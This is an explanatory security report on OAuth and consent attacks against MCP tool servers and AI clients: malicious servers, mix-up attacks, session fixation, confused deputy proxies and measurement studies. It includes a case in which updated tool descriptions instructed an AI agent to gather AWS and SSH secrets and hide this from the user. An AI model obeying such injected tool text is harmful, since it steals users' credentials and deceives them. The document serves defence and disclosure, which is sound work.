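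The CoPhish work also led to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), which reported that Microsoft's activity log had missed four kinds of change to an agent, including changes to its authentication and sharing settings. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in later tests the log again recorded two of these kinds of change only sometimes or not at all, including one involving authentication settings. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. An organisation that relied on the log could miss signs that someone had tampered with an agent's login.

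### Why the request seems to fit

A phisher writing to a stranger has to guess what they might believe, but a malicious tool server can often work this out from the tool call, because the arguments describe the user's task. For example, a calendar server asked to find time for an interview at a particular company can claim to need mail access to check whether the company has confirmed. The server can also choose when to send the request. It can do several jobs well first, then withhold the next result until the user responds, so that refusing might mean abandoning a half-finished task.

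*When MCP Servers Attack* gives a cruder example, in which a restaurant-booking tool announces a lottery for a free meal and requests the user's government ID number to claim the prize. Many people would find that strange, but a request for one more permission, with a reason taken from the user's own task, should be much harder to recognise as malicious.

The server can also avoid elicitation and put a link in the tool's result for the model to pass on to the user. The client then receives no URL-mode request, so the user doesn't get the consent prompt that MCP requires for such requests. The same study tested malicious tool output on ten combinations of AI application and model, 15 times each, and the attack succeeded every time. The applications did not filter the output, and the models relayed it to the user. The study dates from 2025 and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, so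 the result may not hold for current models.

Impersonating a known server removes another reason for doubt. In one experiment, a false server named `official-paypal-server` was available alongside the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`. Attacks using deceptive server descriptions like this succeeded in 94% of trials on average, so the model may select the impostor before the user has made any choice.

The user may also fail to tell a malicious server from a genuine one. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a false document scanner that copies a genuine tool's name, description and supposed provider. The client might show two identical entries, or merge them and keep the wrong one. Server directories offer uneven protection. SlashID, citing the security company UpGuard, reports that GitHub's closely moderated registry had only 57 entries, while the unmoderated MCP.so had more than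 17,000. Smithery, another directory, had over 3,500 servers, of which 8% were verified.

An attacker may be able to choose the server's name in the directory and the application's name on the consent page, and the client may repeat the server's name in its own prompt. The matching names seem to the user to confirm one another, although the attacker chose them all. A service that reviews applications before listing them could catch one falsely using a well-known name, but it has little chance to do so if applications can register automatically without an identity check.

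### Servers that behave well at first

Users and reviewers can only judge a server by what it has done so far. Bhatt and colleagues call it a "rug pull" when a provider changes a tool's behaviour after the user has approved it, without triggering a new request for consent. Their example is a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information. The operator of a remote server can make such a change on their own machines. *When MCP Servers Attack* notes that a local server's start-up settings may make the client fetch the latest version each time, so even a user who read the original code can end up running different code.

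Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called `productivity-suite` that offered to format and summarise text. It behaved normally until a client had made three tool calls, so a short inspection would have found nothing wrong. The server then returned new tool descriptions, which instructed the AI agent to look for AWS credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and similar secrets, and to hide this from the user.

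In August 2026, someone using a single GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing changes to 23 AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Most of the proposals added the server to a project's MCP settings. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had closed 19, left four open and merged none through GitHub's normal process. Fogel reported no stolen credentials. The campaign targeted secrets on the user's computer through the agent, without asking the user to log in.

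A delayed attack can be even harder to notice when it uses a login. If the calendar tool obtained mail access on the first day, its operator can wait months before copying the mail, with no new consent page, for as long as the tokens work or the server can renew them. In a similar case reported by Fogel, a counterfeit MCP package called `postmark-mcp` attracted users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing email. If the calendar tool initially requested access only to the calendar, it would need a second approval to reach the mail, but by then the user would have had good experiences with it.

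Fogel recommends that clients record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This would have revealed the change in `productivity-suite`, but not that the calendar tool had started reading mail. The tool's definition could stay the same, and the server would use its token to call Google directly, without going through the client.

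## How can a genuine login page still send credentials to an attacker?

Besides consent phishing, a malicious tool server can sometimes steal a login that the user meant for their own AI application. The login page is real, and the consent page may name an application the user already trusts. But after the user approves, the client sends the authorization code to the attacker.

The login at risk is the client's own login to the tool server. This login does not use URL-mode elicitation, so the user does not see the consent prompt that MCP requires for a server's link. The AI application itself asks the authorization server for access, so it has the client ID and redeems the authorization code.

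### How the client finds the login page

A client may connect to servers that its developers have never heard of, so it has to ask each one where to log in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out two lookups. First, the client fetches a document from the tool server that names one or more authorization servers. If there are several, the client chooses one. It then fetches that authorization server's metadata from a standard address, such as `https://auth.example.com/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`. The metadata includes these fields:

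- `issuer`, the authorization server's identifier, written as a web address
- `authorization_endpoint`, the login page that the client opens in the user's browser
- `token_endpoint`, the address to which the client sends the authorization code in exchange for tokens
- `registration_endpoint`, an optional address where a client can get a client ID automatically

The user can see the login page's address in the browser, but not the token endpoint's address, because the client contacts that endpoint directly. The two addresses can be on different domains even at legitimate services. For example, Google's login page is at `accounts.google.com` and its token endpoint is at `oauth2.googleapis.com`.

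A malicious tool server can therefore name an authorization server that its own operator runs, with metadata that lists any addresses the operator likes. (The same lookups can lead a client to send requests to addresses inside a private network, which is a separate problem.)

### The attack, message by message

Suppose a user has an account with a project tracker, whose login service is at `honest.example`. They add a free chart-drawing server to their AI application, unaware that an attacker runs it at `attacker.example`. The attack, which Belt, in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, describes in detail, would go like this:

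1. The client contacts the chart server without a token. The server replies with a 401 error and can state which permissions the client should request.
2. The client fetches the chart server's document, which names `attacker.example` as the authorization server.
3. The client fetches the metadata from `attacker.example`. The authorization endpoint is the tracker's real login page, but the token endpoint is an address at `attacker.example`.
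4. The client obtains a client ID if it doesn't have one, and generates a PKCE verifier. It opens the tracker's login page with the matching challenge in the link.
5. The user logs in to the tracker and approves the request.
6. The tracker sends the browser back to the client's redirect URI with an authorization code.
7. The client sends the code, the verifier, its client ID and any client secret to `attacker.example`.
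8. The attacker sends the same values to the tracker's real token endpoint and receives an access token for the user's account.

This is a mix-up attack, in which a client receives a code from one authorization server and sends it to another. The attacker can then issue the client a token that the chart server accepts, so the charts appear as promised and the user has little reason to suspect anything.

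PKCE doesn't prevent this attack. The client sends the attacker the verifier along with the code, so the tracker's check succeeds. The `state` check also succeeds because the client did start this login, and the redirect URI is correct because the tracker returns the code to the right application.

The code expires within minutes and works only once, so the attacker has to redeem it quickly. A client secret is more valuable because it usually remains valid until somebody changes it, and because it lets the attacker pose as the application in later logins.

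The attacker can also influence which permissions the token carries, because under the Model Context Protocol, clients are supposed to treat the permissions named in the 401 error as authoritative for the current request. The tracker's consent page would still list those permissions, but under the name of an application the user knows.

### The client ID the attacker needs

At step 4, the link contains a client ID and a redirect URI. The tracker will issue a code only if it recognises the ID and accepts that redirect URI for it. Belt's walk-through omits this requirement. The attacker's server invents a client ID, which a real service would reject as unknown. The demonstration avoided this problem because the attacker's server also acted as the login page. It showed that a vulnerable client would send the code and verifier to the attacker's server, but not that a real service would issue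 the code.

How an attacker could meet this requirement depends on how the client registers:

- A developer may have registered the client with the tracker in advance and stored the resulting ID and secret. If the client doesn't record which authorization server issued them, it may use them in the login that the attacker set up, and the attacker receives the secret as well.
- The client may use a Client ID Metadata Document, the method that MCP now prefers to dynamic registration. Its ID is then a public web address, which Model Context Protocol describes as stable, and the document at that address lists the client's redirect URIs. If the tracker supports this method, it will accept the ID without any effort by the attacker.
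- If the tracker offers dynamic registration to anyone, the attacker can copy the redirect URIs from the client's own registration request, register them with the tracker and pass the new ID back to the client. The consent page then shows whatever application name the attacker registered, which can be a copy of the real one.

Even with metadata documents, blocking a domain does not stop a mix-up attack, because the domain in the client ID belongs to a legitimate application. Blocking it would lock out that application's users.

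### A login page that redirects

In an older form of the attack, the metadata lists a login page at `attacker.example` instead of the tracker's, and that page immediately redirects the browser to the tracker. The attacker copies the client's `state` value into the redirect link so that the client will accept the reply.

The redirect form also gets around a protection that might stop the direct form. In the direct form, the client's `resource` parameter shows the tracker that the token is for the chart server, so a tracker that checks the parameter could refuse the request. With a redirect, the attacker writes the request that reaches the tracker and can change the parameter. Draft security guidance from the Model Context Protocol says the parameter doesn't help here.

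Lauber, the Microsoft product manager who led MCP's working group on mix-up attacks, says in the slides *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that security researchers have known about these attacks on OAuth since 2016. The attack requires a client that deals with several authorization servers and uses the same redirect URI for all of them. Lauber argues that MCP is especially prone to it because clients and authorization servers often don't know about each other in advance. In the slides' example, a tool server lists a lookalike called "Gu1nea P1g" beside the real "Guinea Pig" login server, and the user picks the wrong one. The false server passes a working token back to the client, so nobody notices the attack.

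*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this attack that targets hosted AI platforms where the public can contribute tools. Suppose such a platform has registered with the tracker and keeps the client secret on its own machines. A user tries the attacker's tool, and the attacker's login page redirects the browser to the tracker with the platform's client ID, which is not secret. If the user has connected the tracker before, the tracker may issue a code without asking for consent again. The platform has recorded that this login belongs to the attacker's tool, so it sends the code to the attacker.

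The attacker can't redeem the code directly because they lack the platform's secret. But they can start a tracker login from their own account on the platform and substitute the user's code. The platform then redeems that code with its secret and connects the user's tracker account to the attacker's platform account.

### What the two issuer checks catch

A client can detect these attacks by tracking which authorization server it is dealing with. OAuth standards provide two checks for this, both based on the issuer.

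RFC 8414, the standard for authorization server metadata, requires the `issuer` value in the metadata to be identical to the issuer identifier the client used to build the metadata URL. If a client fetches metadata from `attacker.example` and the `issuer` field contains `https://honest.example`, the client must discard the metadata.

RFC 9207 adds a check after the user has logged in. The authorization server includes its issuer in the `iss` parameter of its reply to the client. Before sending the code anywhere, the client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded at the start. In the chart example, the recorded issuer is the attacker's, but `iss` is the tracker's, so the client aborts the login.

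Each check fails against something the other can catch:

| What the attacker's metadata contains | Metadata check (RFC 8414) | Login-response check (RFC 9207) |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker's issuer and the attacker's token endpoint | Rejects the metadata | Passes, because both values are the tracker's |
| The attacker's issuer and the tracker's login page | Passes | Rejects the login if the tracker sends `iss` |
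| The attacker's issuer and a login page that redirects to the tracker's | Passes | Rejects the login if the tracker sends `iss` |

Belt's own sample metadata belongs in the second row. It correctly lists the attacker's address as the issuer, so the metadata check, Belt's first suggested fix, would not have caught it. Belt also suggested that clients require the issuer and all the endpoints to share a single web origin. This would stop the direct attack but not the redirect, and it would break logins at legitimate services such as Google that spread their endpoints over several domains. The July 2026 revision of MCP does not include this rule.

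The revision requires clients to perform both checks. The client must compare the `iss` value character by character, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. It must also check `iss` in error replies, and must not show the user the error text if the issuer is wrong. Lauber (2026) notes in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the change, that the metadata check was already compulsory under RFC 8414.

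The main gap is that authorization servers only "should" send `iss`. Lauber chose "should" over "must" because not every server sends it yet. A server that does send it must declare this in its metadata, and the client must then reject any reply without it. But in a mix-up attack the client reads the attacker's metadata, which can omit that declaration. If the tracker sends no `iss` either, MCP's rules have the client proceed, and the attack succeeds even though the client followed every rule for checking the issuer.

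A future revision of MCP is expected to change "should" to "must". That would help with authorization servers built for MCP, but it would not bind a service like GitHub, which runs its login for many kinds of applications and may never adopt the MCP rules.

The working group also considered giving each authorization server its own redirect URI. A code from the tracker would then arrive at the tracker's callback address while the client was expecting a reply at the attacker's. This defence works only if the client compares the two addresses. Würtele and colleagues point out that the attack on hosted platforms still succeeds if the platform skips this check. Lauber rejected separate URIs for MCP because Client ID Metadata Documents are fixed and can't list an address for every possible issuer.

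The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also requires clients to store credentials under the issuer that provided them. It forbids clients to reuse those credentials with a different authorization server and directs them to register again if a tool server changes its authorization server. These rules protect a stored client secret even when the other two checks can't, provided the client can identify which authorization server issued it.

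### The flaw in the official Python SDK

The official MCP Python SDK, a software kit for building clients and servers, lacked some of these protections until September 2026. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that affected clients could send the client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to an attacker's token endpoint. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw to the maintainers, completed the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid access token, which Belt's demonstration had not done. Cycode found that the token carried whatever permissions the application had been granted.

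| Release line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw affected clients that used the SDK's own OAuth code over the web and held credentials for a real login service. It did not affect tool servers built with the SDK, clients that connect only to programs on the same computer, or clients that attach their own tokens. As of 29 September, the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

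The flaw's severity depended on whether a person took part in the login. It scored 6.5 out of 10 for the SDK's interactive login component, `OAuthClientProvider`, because somebody has to start the login and approve it. It scored 7.5 for `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, which let a program log in by itself. A scheduled job that connects to a malicious server could expose its credentials with nobody watching.

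Updating to a fixed version does not protect these two providers unless the developer also sets the `issuer=` option, which names the login service the credentials belong to. A program that logs in by itself opens no browser and receives no login reply, so there is no `iss` to compare. The metadata check passes if the attacker's server correctly reports its own issuer. Without the `issuer=` setting, the SDK therefore cannot detect that the credentials were meant for a different service.

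Developers could easily overlook the missing setting, because version 1.30.0 warns about it with a type of message that Python hides by default. An older provider, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, doesn't have the setting, so its users have to switch to one of the other two. Developers also need to clear stored registrations once after updating, because the old records don't identify the login service that issued them. If a client may already have connected to a malicious server, developers should replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

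`PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` proves its identity with a signed statement and never sends the private key. That limits the loss but doesn't always prevent impersonation. Würtele and colleagues describe how a malicious authorization server can obtain a statement that an honest server will accept. The attack works if the client has the same ID and key at both servers and addresses the statement to the honest server's token endpoint. They recommend that clients address each statement only to the validated issuer.

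The maintainers had been told publicly about the underlying problem months before they fixed it. In early 2026 Belt reported it to Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, and quoted the SDK code that accepted metadata without checking the issuer. Anthropic agreed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate, because a public request to make the RFC 9207 check mandatory already existed. Belt then published the details before there was a patch. The fixed versions came out on 7 September, about six weeks after the MCP revision that required both checks.

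In the meantime, a developer comparing clients could have wrongly concluded that version 2.0.0 of the MCP Python SDK was safe. On 31 July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026) listed that version as the only client in its compatibility table that validated the issuer, and Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) recorded no issuer validation in the older line. Both versions turned out to be vulnerable. Version 2.0.0 was probably vulnerable because it compared `iss` with an issuer taken from unchecked metadata. According to the MCP specification, the comparison offers no protection in that case, since an attacker can supply the value the client expects.

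### Mitiga's attack on Claude Code

In May 2026 the security firm Mitiga showed another way to steal OAuth tokens through MCP, this time from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Daily Security Review's *RCE, MCP OAuth Hijack, and Prompt Injection Found in Claude Dev Tools* describes how an attacker could redirect the agent's MCP traffic and capture tokens without any visible warning. Underhill's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* (2026) reports that the researchers used npm hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer installs a JavaScript package.

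The result resembles that of a mix-up attack, but the weakness is different. In a mix-up attack, the client chooses to connect to a malicious server, which then misdirects the login, and the attacker needs no access to the user's computer or network. In the attack Mitiga describes, the attacker intercepts traffic between Claude Code and the services it uses. Issuer checks would probably do little against this, because the login can be genuine and the attacker can take the token from the redirected traffic afterwards.

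Mitiga reported the attack on 10 April, and Anthropic replied two days later that it was out of scope. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Anthropic reasoned that the user had already consented to what might follow. Malicious code on a developer's machine can often steal credentials without using MCP, which supports Anthropic's position, but people who install a package are unlikely to realise that it could redirect their agent's connections. Mitiga advises organisations to watch for unusual token renewals and for changes to Claude Code's configuration or the addresses of its MCP servers.

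## How can an attacker capture a token through an honest server?

An honest tool server can give an attacker access to another person's account if it misidentifies whose login it is handling. The attacker may be another user of the server or a stranger who registers an application with it. In most of these attacks, the victim only has to open a link that leads to the real login page of a service they may already have connected.

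### Alice starts a login and Bob finishes it

Model Context Protocol illustrates the problem with two users of one server. Alice is malicious and Bob is not. Suppose the server lists GitHub issues and doesn't check who opens its links:

1. Alice asks her AI application for a list of issues. The server has no GitHub token for her, so it returns a URL-mode request.
2. The link leads to GitHub's authorization page. The server records that this login belongs to Alice.
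3. Alice's client shows her the link and asks whether to open it.
4. Alice copies the link and sends it to Bob, perhaps with a note that his GitHub connection has expired.
5. Bob opens the link. GitHub's real consent page names a tool server he already uses, and he approves.
6. GitHub sends Bob's browser back to the tool server with an authorization code. The server sees that Alice started this login and exchanges the code for tokens.
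7. The server stores the tokens for Bob's account under Alice's identity.

Alice never sees the tokens, but the next time she asks for a list of issues, the server uses Bob's token and returns the issues from Bob's private repositories.

Alice's client followed the rules by showing her the full address and waiting for her consent, but the prompt protected nobody because Alice is the attacker. Bob got the link by email or chat, so no client prompted him. A clearer prompt would make no difference, and Alice could also use a client she wrote herself. Only the server can detect that one person started the login and another finished it.

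Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, call this attack cross-user OAuth session fixation. They explain that OAuth's usual checks miss it; the PKCE check, for example, passes because the same tool server makes the authorization request and redeems the code.

The `state` value is meant to link GitHub's reply to the browser in which the login began. Developers mostly use it to prevent the reverse attack, in which a victim unknowingly finishes a login to the attacker's account. In Alice's attack, the login began in an AI application, and no browser was involved until Bob clicked the link. If the server sets its cookie when somebody opens the link, the cookie goes into Bob's browser and matches the `state` value in GitHub's reply.

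Luo and colleagues found 40 vendors susceptible to the attack, including makers of ordinary apps, automation platforms and infrastructure for AI agents. One was Amazon, whose Bedrock AgentCore service runs AI agents for other companies. In the demonstration, a single click connected a victim's Dropbox to the attacker's account, with no consent page if the victim had approved the connection before. Amazon has fixed the flaw. Luo and colleagues also examined 27 Android apps that link to users' accounts on other services and found 23 vulnerable.

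### Checking who is in the browser

MCP requires the server to check that the user who triggered the request is the one who completes the login. The server usually does this by sending the user to a "connect" page on its own site, such as `https://mcp.example.com/connect?...`, before sending them to GitHub.

The page compares two identities. One comes from the access token that Alice's client attached to the tool call, and the other from the session cookie of whoever is logged in to the tool server's site in this browser. Each corresponds to a `sub` (subject) claim, the identifier that the tool server's authorization server has assigned to that user. When Bob opens Alice's link, the two identifiers differ and the page stops. If Bob has no session in that browser, he has to log in first, which identifies him to the page.

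Both identifiers must come from a login that the server can verify. Typing "I am joe@example.com" doesn't prove a user's identity. The check must also work even if someone changes the link. If the page read the expected user's name from the link, Alice could replace her name with Bob's before sending the link. A tool server without its own website can't use a session cookie, and MCP leaves the developer to find another method.

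An attacker can still get around a check made only on the connect page. Alice can open the page herself, pass the check, and be redirected to GitHub. She then copies the GitHub address from her browser and sends it to Bob, who never visits the connect page. Barbettini and Dawson therefore wanted servers to verify the user's identity at both the start and the end of the process.

A server can close the gap by setting a cookie in Alice's browser after she passes the identity check, and by refusing any reply from a browser without that cookie. MCP's general rule covers this case, but its sample diagram shows the identity check only on the connect page. When the browser returns from GitHub, the only check shown is that the redirect URI belongs to the tool server. A developer who implemented only the checks in the diagram could leave the gap open.

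Identity checks help only if the server is honest, since a server engaged in consent phishing would have no reason to perform them.

### What the returned state can prove

Model Context Protocol suggests using `requestState`, the string that the client sends back when it repeats a tool call, in place of the old `elicitationId`. A server that needs to recognise a login across several attempts can put its own identifier in that string.

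The cryptographic check on the string shows that Alice hasn't altered it, but doesn't stop someone from using a genuine string in the wrong place. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that servers put three more things inside the protected part and verify them on return:

- the identity of the user the string was made for, so that nobody else can present it
- a short expiry time
- the name of the original request and a digest (a short fingerprint) of its main parameters, so that the string doesn't work for a different request

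Even then, the same user can reuse the string for the same request until the string expires. If a second use would do harm, as with a single-use voucher, the server has to keep a record of the strings it has accepted.

Checking `requestState` doesn't replace the check in the browser, because the string travels between the client and the tool server and never passes through Bob's browser. In the attack, Alice's client returns her own string unaltered, on time and with the right request, so every check on it passes. The server then looks up the token stored for Alice, which gives access to Bob's account.

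### One client ID for every application

The second group of attacks exploits the way many companies add a tool server to a service they already run. AI applications often rely on dynamic client registration to connect to a new server, but existing login services rarely offer it. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested supported it.

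Many companies therefore use the tool server as a proxy between AI applications and the company's existing authorization server. The operator registers the tool server once, by hand, with that authorization server and receives one fixed client ID. The tool server also runs its own authorization server, where any AI application can register. When a user logs in, the AI application sends the browser to the tool server, which redirects it to the company's login page. The company's authorization server then returns a code to the tool server, which redeems it and issues its own code to the AI application.

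The company's authorization server sees the same client ID whichever AI application began the login. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make this exploitable:

- The tool server uses one fixed client ID with the third-party service.
- Any application can register with the tool server.
- The third-party service remembers the user's consent, for instance in a cookie.
- The tool server doesn't ask for the user's consent to each new application.

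Suppose Bob has already connected his usual AI application to such a server. An attacker registers an application with the same server, giving a redirect URI on their own site, and sends Bob a link that starts a login for the attacker's application. When Bob clicks it, the third-party service recognises the tool server's client ID and his earlier consent, so it skips the consent page. The tool server then sends an authorization code for the attacker's application to the attacker's redirect URI. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker's application started the login and holds the verifier.

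Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. The deputy is the tool server, which has permission to act for Bob, and the attacker gets it to use that permission for the attacker's benefit. Alice gained access by having Bob's tokens stored under her name. In this attack, the tokens stay under Bob's name, and the attacker receives a token for the tool server that identifies them as Bob, so they can call any tool he could.

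### Three rounds of attack and repair

Obsidian Security found such flaws in servers run by several well-known organisations and reported them in July and August 2025. The vendors fixed them in late September. Its researchers also found ways around the more obvious repairs:

| What the server relies on | How an attacker gets past it | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The third-party service's consent page | The service remembers the user's earlier consent and skips the page | A consent page on the tool server that names the new application |
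| The tool server's own consent page | The attacker approves it, copies the next address and sends that to the victim | A cookie, set on approval, that the server checks when the browser returns |
| The cookie | The attacker plants their own cookie in the victim's browser through a weak subdomain | A cookie that only the server's exact host name can set |

The payments company Square had the flaw in the second row. Its tool server showed a consent page and then sent the browser to Square's main login service. The researchers registered a test application, approved the first page themselves and captured the address that followed. A user who had connected the tool server before only had to click that address for the test application to receive a code. The resulting token gave access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details.

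Somebody had already reported the flaw, and Square had responded by restricting the redirect URIs that an application could register. But Square applied the rule only to new registrations, so an application that an attacker had registered earlier still worked.

Another server, which Obsidian Security does not name, had no consent page. It wrote the AI application's redirect URI into an unprotected `state` value, so an attacker could substitute their own address without registering anything. The server's token also contained the victim's username and access key, which let the attacker bypass the tool server and use the company's systems directly. This case illustrates why MCP prohibits token passthrough.

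For the third row, the researchers used the website builder Wix. They simulated control of one of its subdomains by editing a settings file on their own computer, so the test shows what an attacker could do with a vulnerable subdomain, but not that Wix had one.

MCP added guidance on these attacks in November 2025. A proxy must now keep a list of the applications each user has approved. Its consent page must name the application, list the permissions requested at the third-party service and show where the code will be sent. The proxy may set the cookie for the `state` check only after the user approves. If it set the cookie when the page loaded, a victim's browser would pass the later check even if the victim had not approved.

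Obsidian Security also recommends accepting only redirect URIs of known kinds, such as addresses on the user's own computer or domains the operator has approved. This measure is simpler, and Obsidian saw it working in practice. hi120ki adds that a service can limit the permissions available to applications that register without identifying themselves, so that they can't change passwords or transfer money.

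The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic client registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. MCP's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, and the attack still works against proxies that offer dynamic registration. Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only three supported Client ID Metadata Documents.

### The same gap in FastMCP

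FastMCP, a Python framework for building tool servers, includes a ready-made login proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), published on 31 March, records a confused deputy flaw in every FastMCP version before 3.2.0.

The flaw matches the second row of the table. According to Mondoo's details of the vulnerability, an attacker could start connecting an application to a FastMCP server, approve the server's consent page and capture the GitHub address that came next. If a victim who had connected to the same server before opened that address while logged in to GitHub, GitHub skipped its own consent page and sent the victim's browser straight back to the proxy. The proxy checked that it had received a valid code and `state`, but not that this was the browser used to approve the application, so it passed the attacker a code for the victim's account.

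The testers confirmed the attack only with GitHub. But the missing check was in the function that handles replies from all login services, so other services that remember consent may also have been exploitable. GitLab lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10.

MCP's guidance on this kind of attack had come out four months earlier. A flaw in a framework also affects more servers than one in Square's server, because developers who used the framework's ready-made proxy instead of writing their own got the flaw with it.

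### How common are these flaws?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such weaknesses across the internet. The researchers found 28,715 candidate addresses through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index connected devices and services. They sent each address an MCP greeting, and 7,973 replied as working MCP servers.

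Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, with no authentication. Another 2,312 relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the risk is probably lower than the first figure suggests. But one server let anyone who could connect to it search a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

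The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail. They watched the login traffic, sent altered requests and confirmed each suspected flaw by hand. Every server had at least one:

| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any redirect URI | 114 |
| The server lets a login omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect URI | 72 |
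| The server accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The first login uses PKCE but the onward login to another service doesn't | 12 |
| The server accepts altered routing information inside `state` | 7 |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 |

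Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although the counts for the nine types add up to 335. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall findings.

The flaws in the first and third rows are most dangerous together. An attacker who registers their own redirect URI still needs the victim's approval, unless the service remembers an earlier approval. The redirect URI on the consent page may be the only sign that the code is going to the attacker. Of the 119 servers, 114 had the first flaw and 72 had the third, so at least 67 had both.

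Showing the address helps less when the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer. Many AI applications receive their codes at a `localhost` address, which means "this computer", and a malicious program can listen at one too. Model Context Protocol notes that Client ID Metadata Documents can't prevent this impersonation by themselves, and recommends an extra warning on the consent page.

The PKCE figure is less alarming than it looks, because requiring PKCE does not stop an attacker who writes the login link. As hi120ki points out, the attacker can put their own challenge in the link and keep the verifier. In one of the case studies, the server accepted an attacker's redirect URI and also allowed logins without PKCE. The researchers say the lack of a PKCE requirement made the stolen code usable, but this attacker could have used the code even with PKCE. Restricting redirect URIs should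 come before requiring PKCE.

The way Zhou and colleagues chose their 119 servers limits how far the results apply to others. They kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because a person would have had to register by hand with each of the others. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed, and 316 behind strict company access controls. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers they found. All of them let strangers register, so it is unsurprising that registration flaws dominate the table, and the finding that 96% accepted any redirect URI can't be generalised to all MCP servers. The search engines may also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks.

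The study also assumes that the tool server and the services behind it are honest and that the attacker comes from outside. It does not estimate how many servers are malicious. The researchers stopped once they had confirmed a flaw, and they tried full attacks only in controlled conditions, so they did not take over real users' accounts. Nine of the vulnerabilities they reported have numbers in the public CVE catalogue, seven of them for open registration.

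### A form sent through somebody else's session

An attacker can also get an honest server to deliver a request for a secret. Belt demonstrated this in *MCP Phantom Task Injection* with a purpose-built server that followed the November 2025 revision of MCP. That revision let a server give each client a session ID, which the client attached to all its later messages. The revision also included tasks, an experimental feature for long jobs that could pause to ask the user for something.

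MCP told servers not to treat the session ID as proof of identity. But a server without a login had no other way to tell its users apart, and session IDs can leak, for example into the logs of a machine that relays traffic. With a leaked ID, the attack took four steps:

1. The attacker sends the server a tool call with the victim's session ID and asks it to run the call as a task.
2. The tool needs a credential, so the server sends a form to the client connected to that session, which is the victim's.
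3. The victim sees a request from a server they chose to trust, and fills in the form.
4. The attacker asks for the result of the task, using the same session ID, and receives the victim's answer.

The label on the form is accurate here because the request comes from the trusted server. In the demonstration, a script approved the form in place of the victim, so the test does not show how many people would approve it.

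Belt reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic reasoned that the server would have to break several existing rules by asking for a secret in a form, failing to tie the session to a user's identity, and handing over a task's result without checking who was asking. Belt accepts that this is fair. Anthropic still passed the report to MCP's maintainers and agreed that the specification should state the authentication requirements for elicitation and tasks more clearly.

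The ban on secrets in forms matters least of the three rules. Belt points out that the server could send a login link instead, and the victim's tokens would then belong to the attacker's task, much as Bob's belonged to Alice. Preventing this requires tying each task to a verified user.

The July 2026 revision removed the route Belt used. It dropped protocol-level sessions and moved tasks to an optional extension. Because a request for input now comes back in the reply to a tool call, an attacker who makes the call gets the form themselves. Servers that still run the older revision don't have this protection.

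Akamai, an internet security company, says the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers must now secure any state they keep. For instance, a server that needs to remember a shopping cart between calls now gives the client an identifier for it, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server gives the cart to anyone who presents the identifier, it recreates the session hijacking problem. MCP forbids treating such an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends storing each one with the verified user's ID.

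### One approval, many callers

A server can store a token under the right user's name and still use it for someone else. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* calls this caller identity confusion. A user logs in once, and the server keeps the resulting permission for later tool calls. If it doesn't check who makes those calls, any program that can reach the server can use the permission. The attacker never holds the token but gets much of the access that stealing it would give. The login itself can't prevent this, because it was genuine and ended before the attacker got involved.

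The researchers built a tool that traces a server's code from an incoming tool call to each sensitive operation and looks for an authorization check along the way. In some cases it also runs the server to test whether an earlier login is enough for a call to succeed. They applied it to 6,137 servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because authorization was missing or the server reused an old authorization. Among servers for software developers, the share was 52%.

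These figures describe a pattern in the code, and the danger depends on who can reach the server. A stored login does little harm if the server runs on one person's computer and accepts calls only from that person's client. The same code becomes dangerous when a company puts it on a network for all its staff, or when other programs on the computer can call it. In a separate check of 87 popular open-source MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

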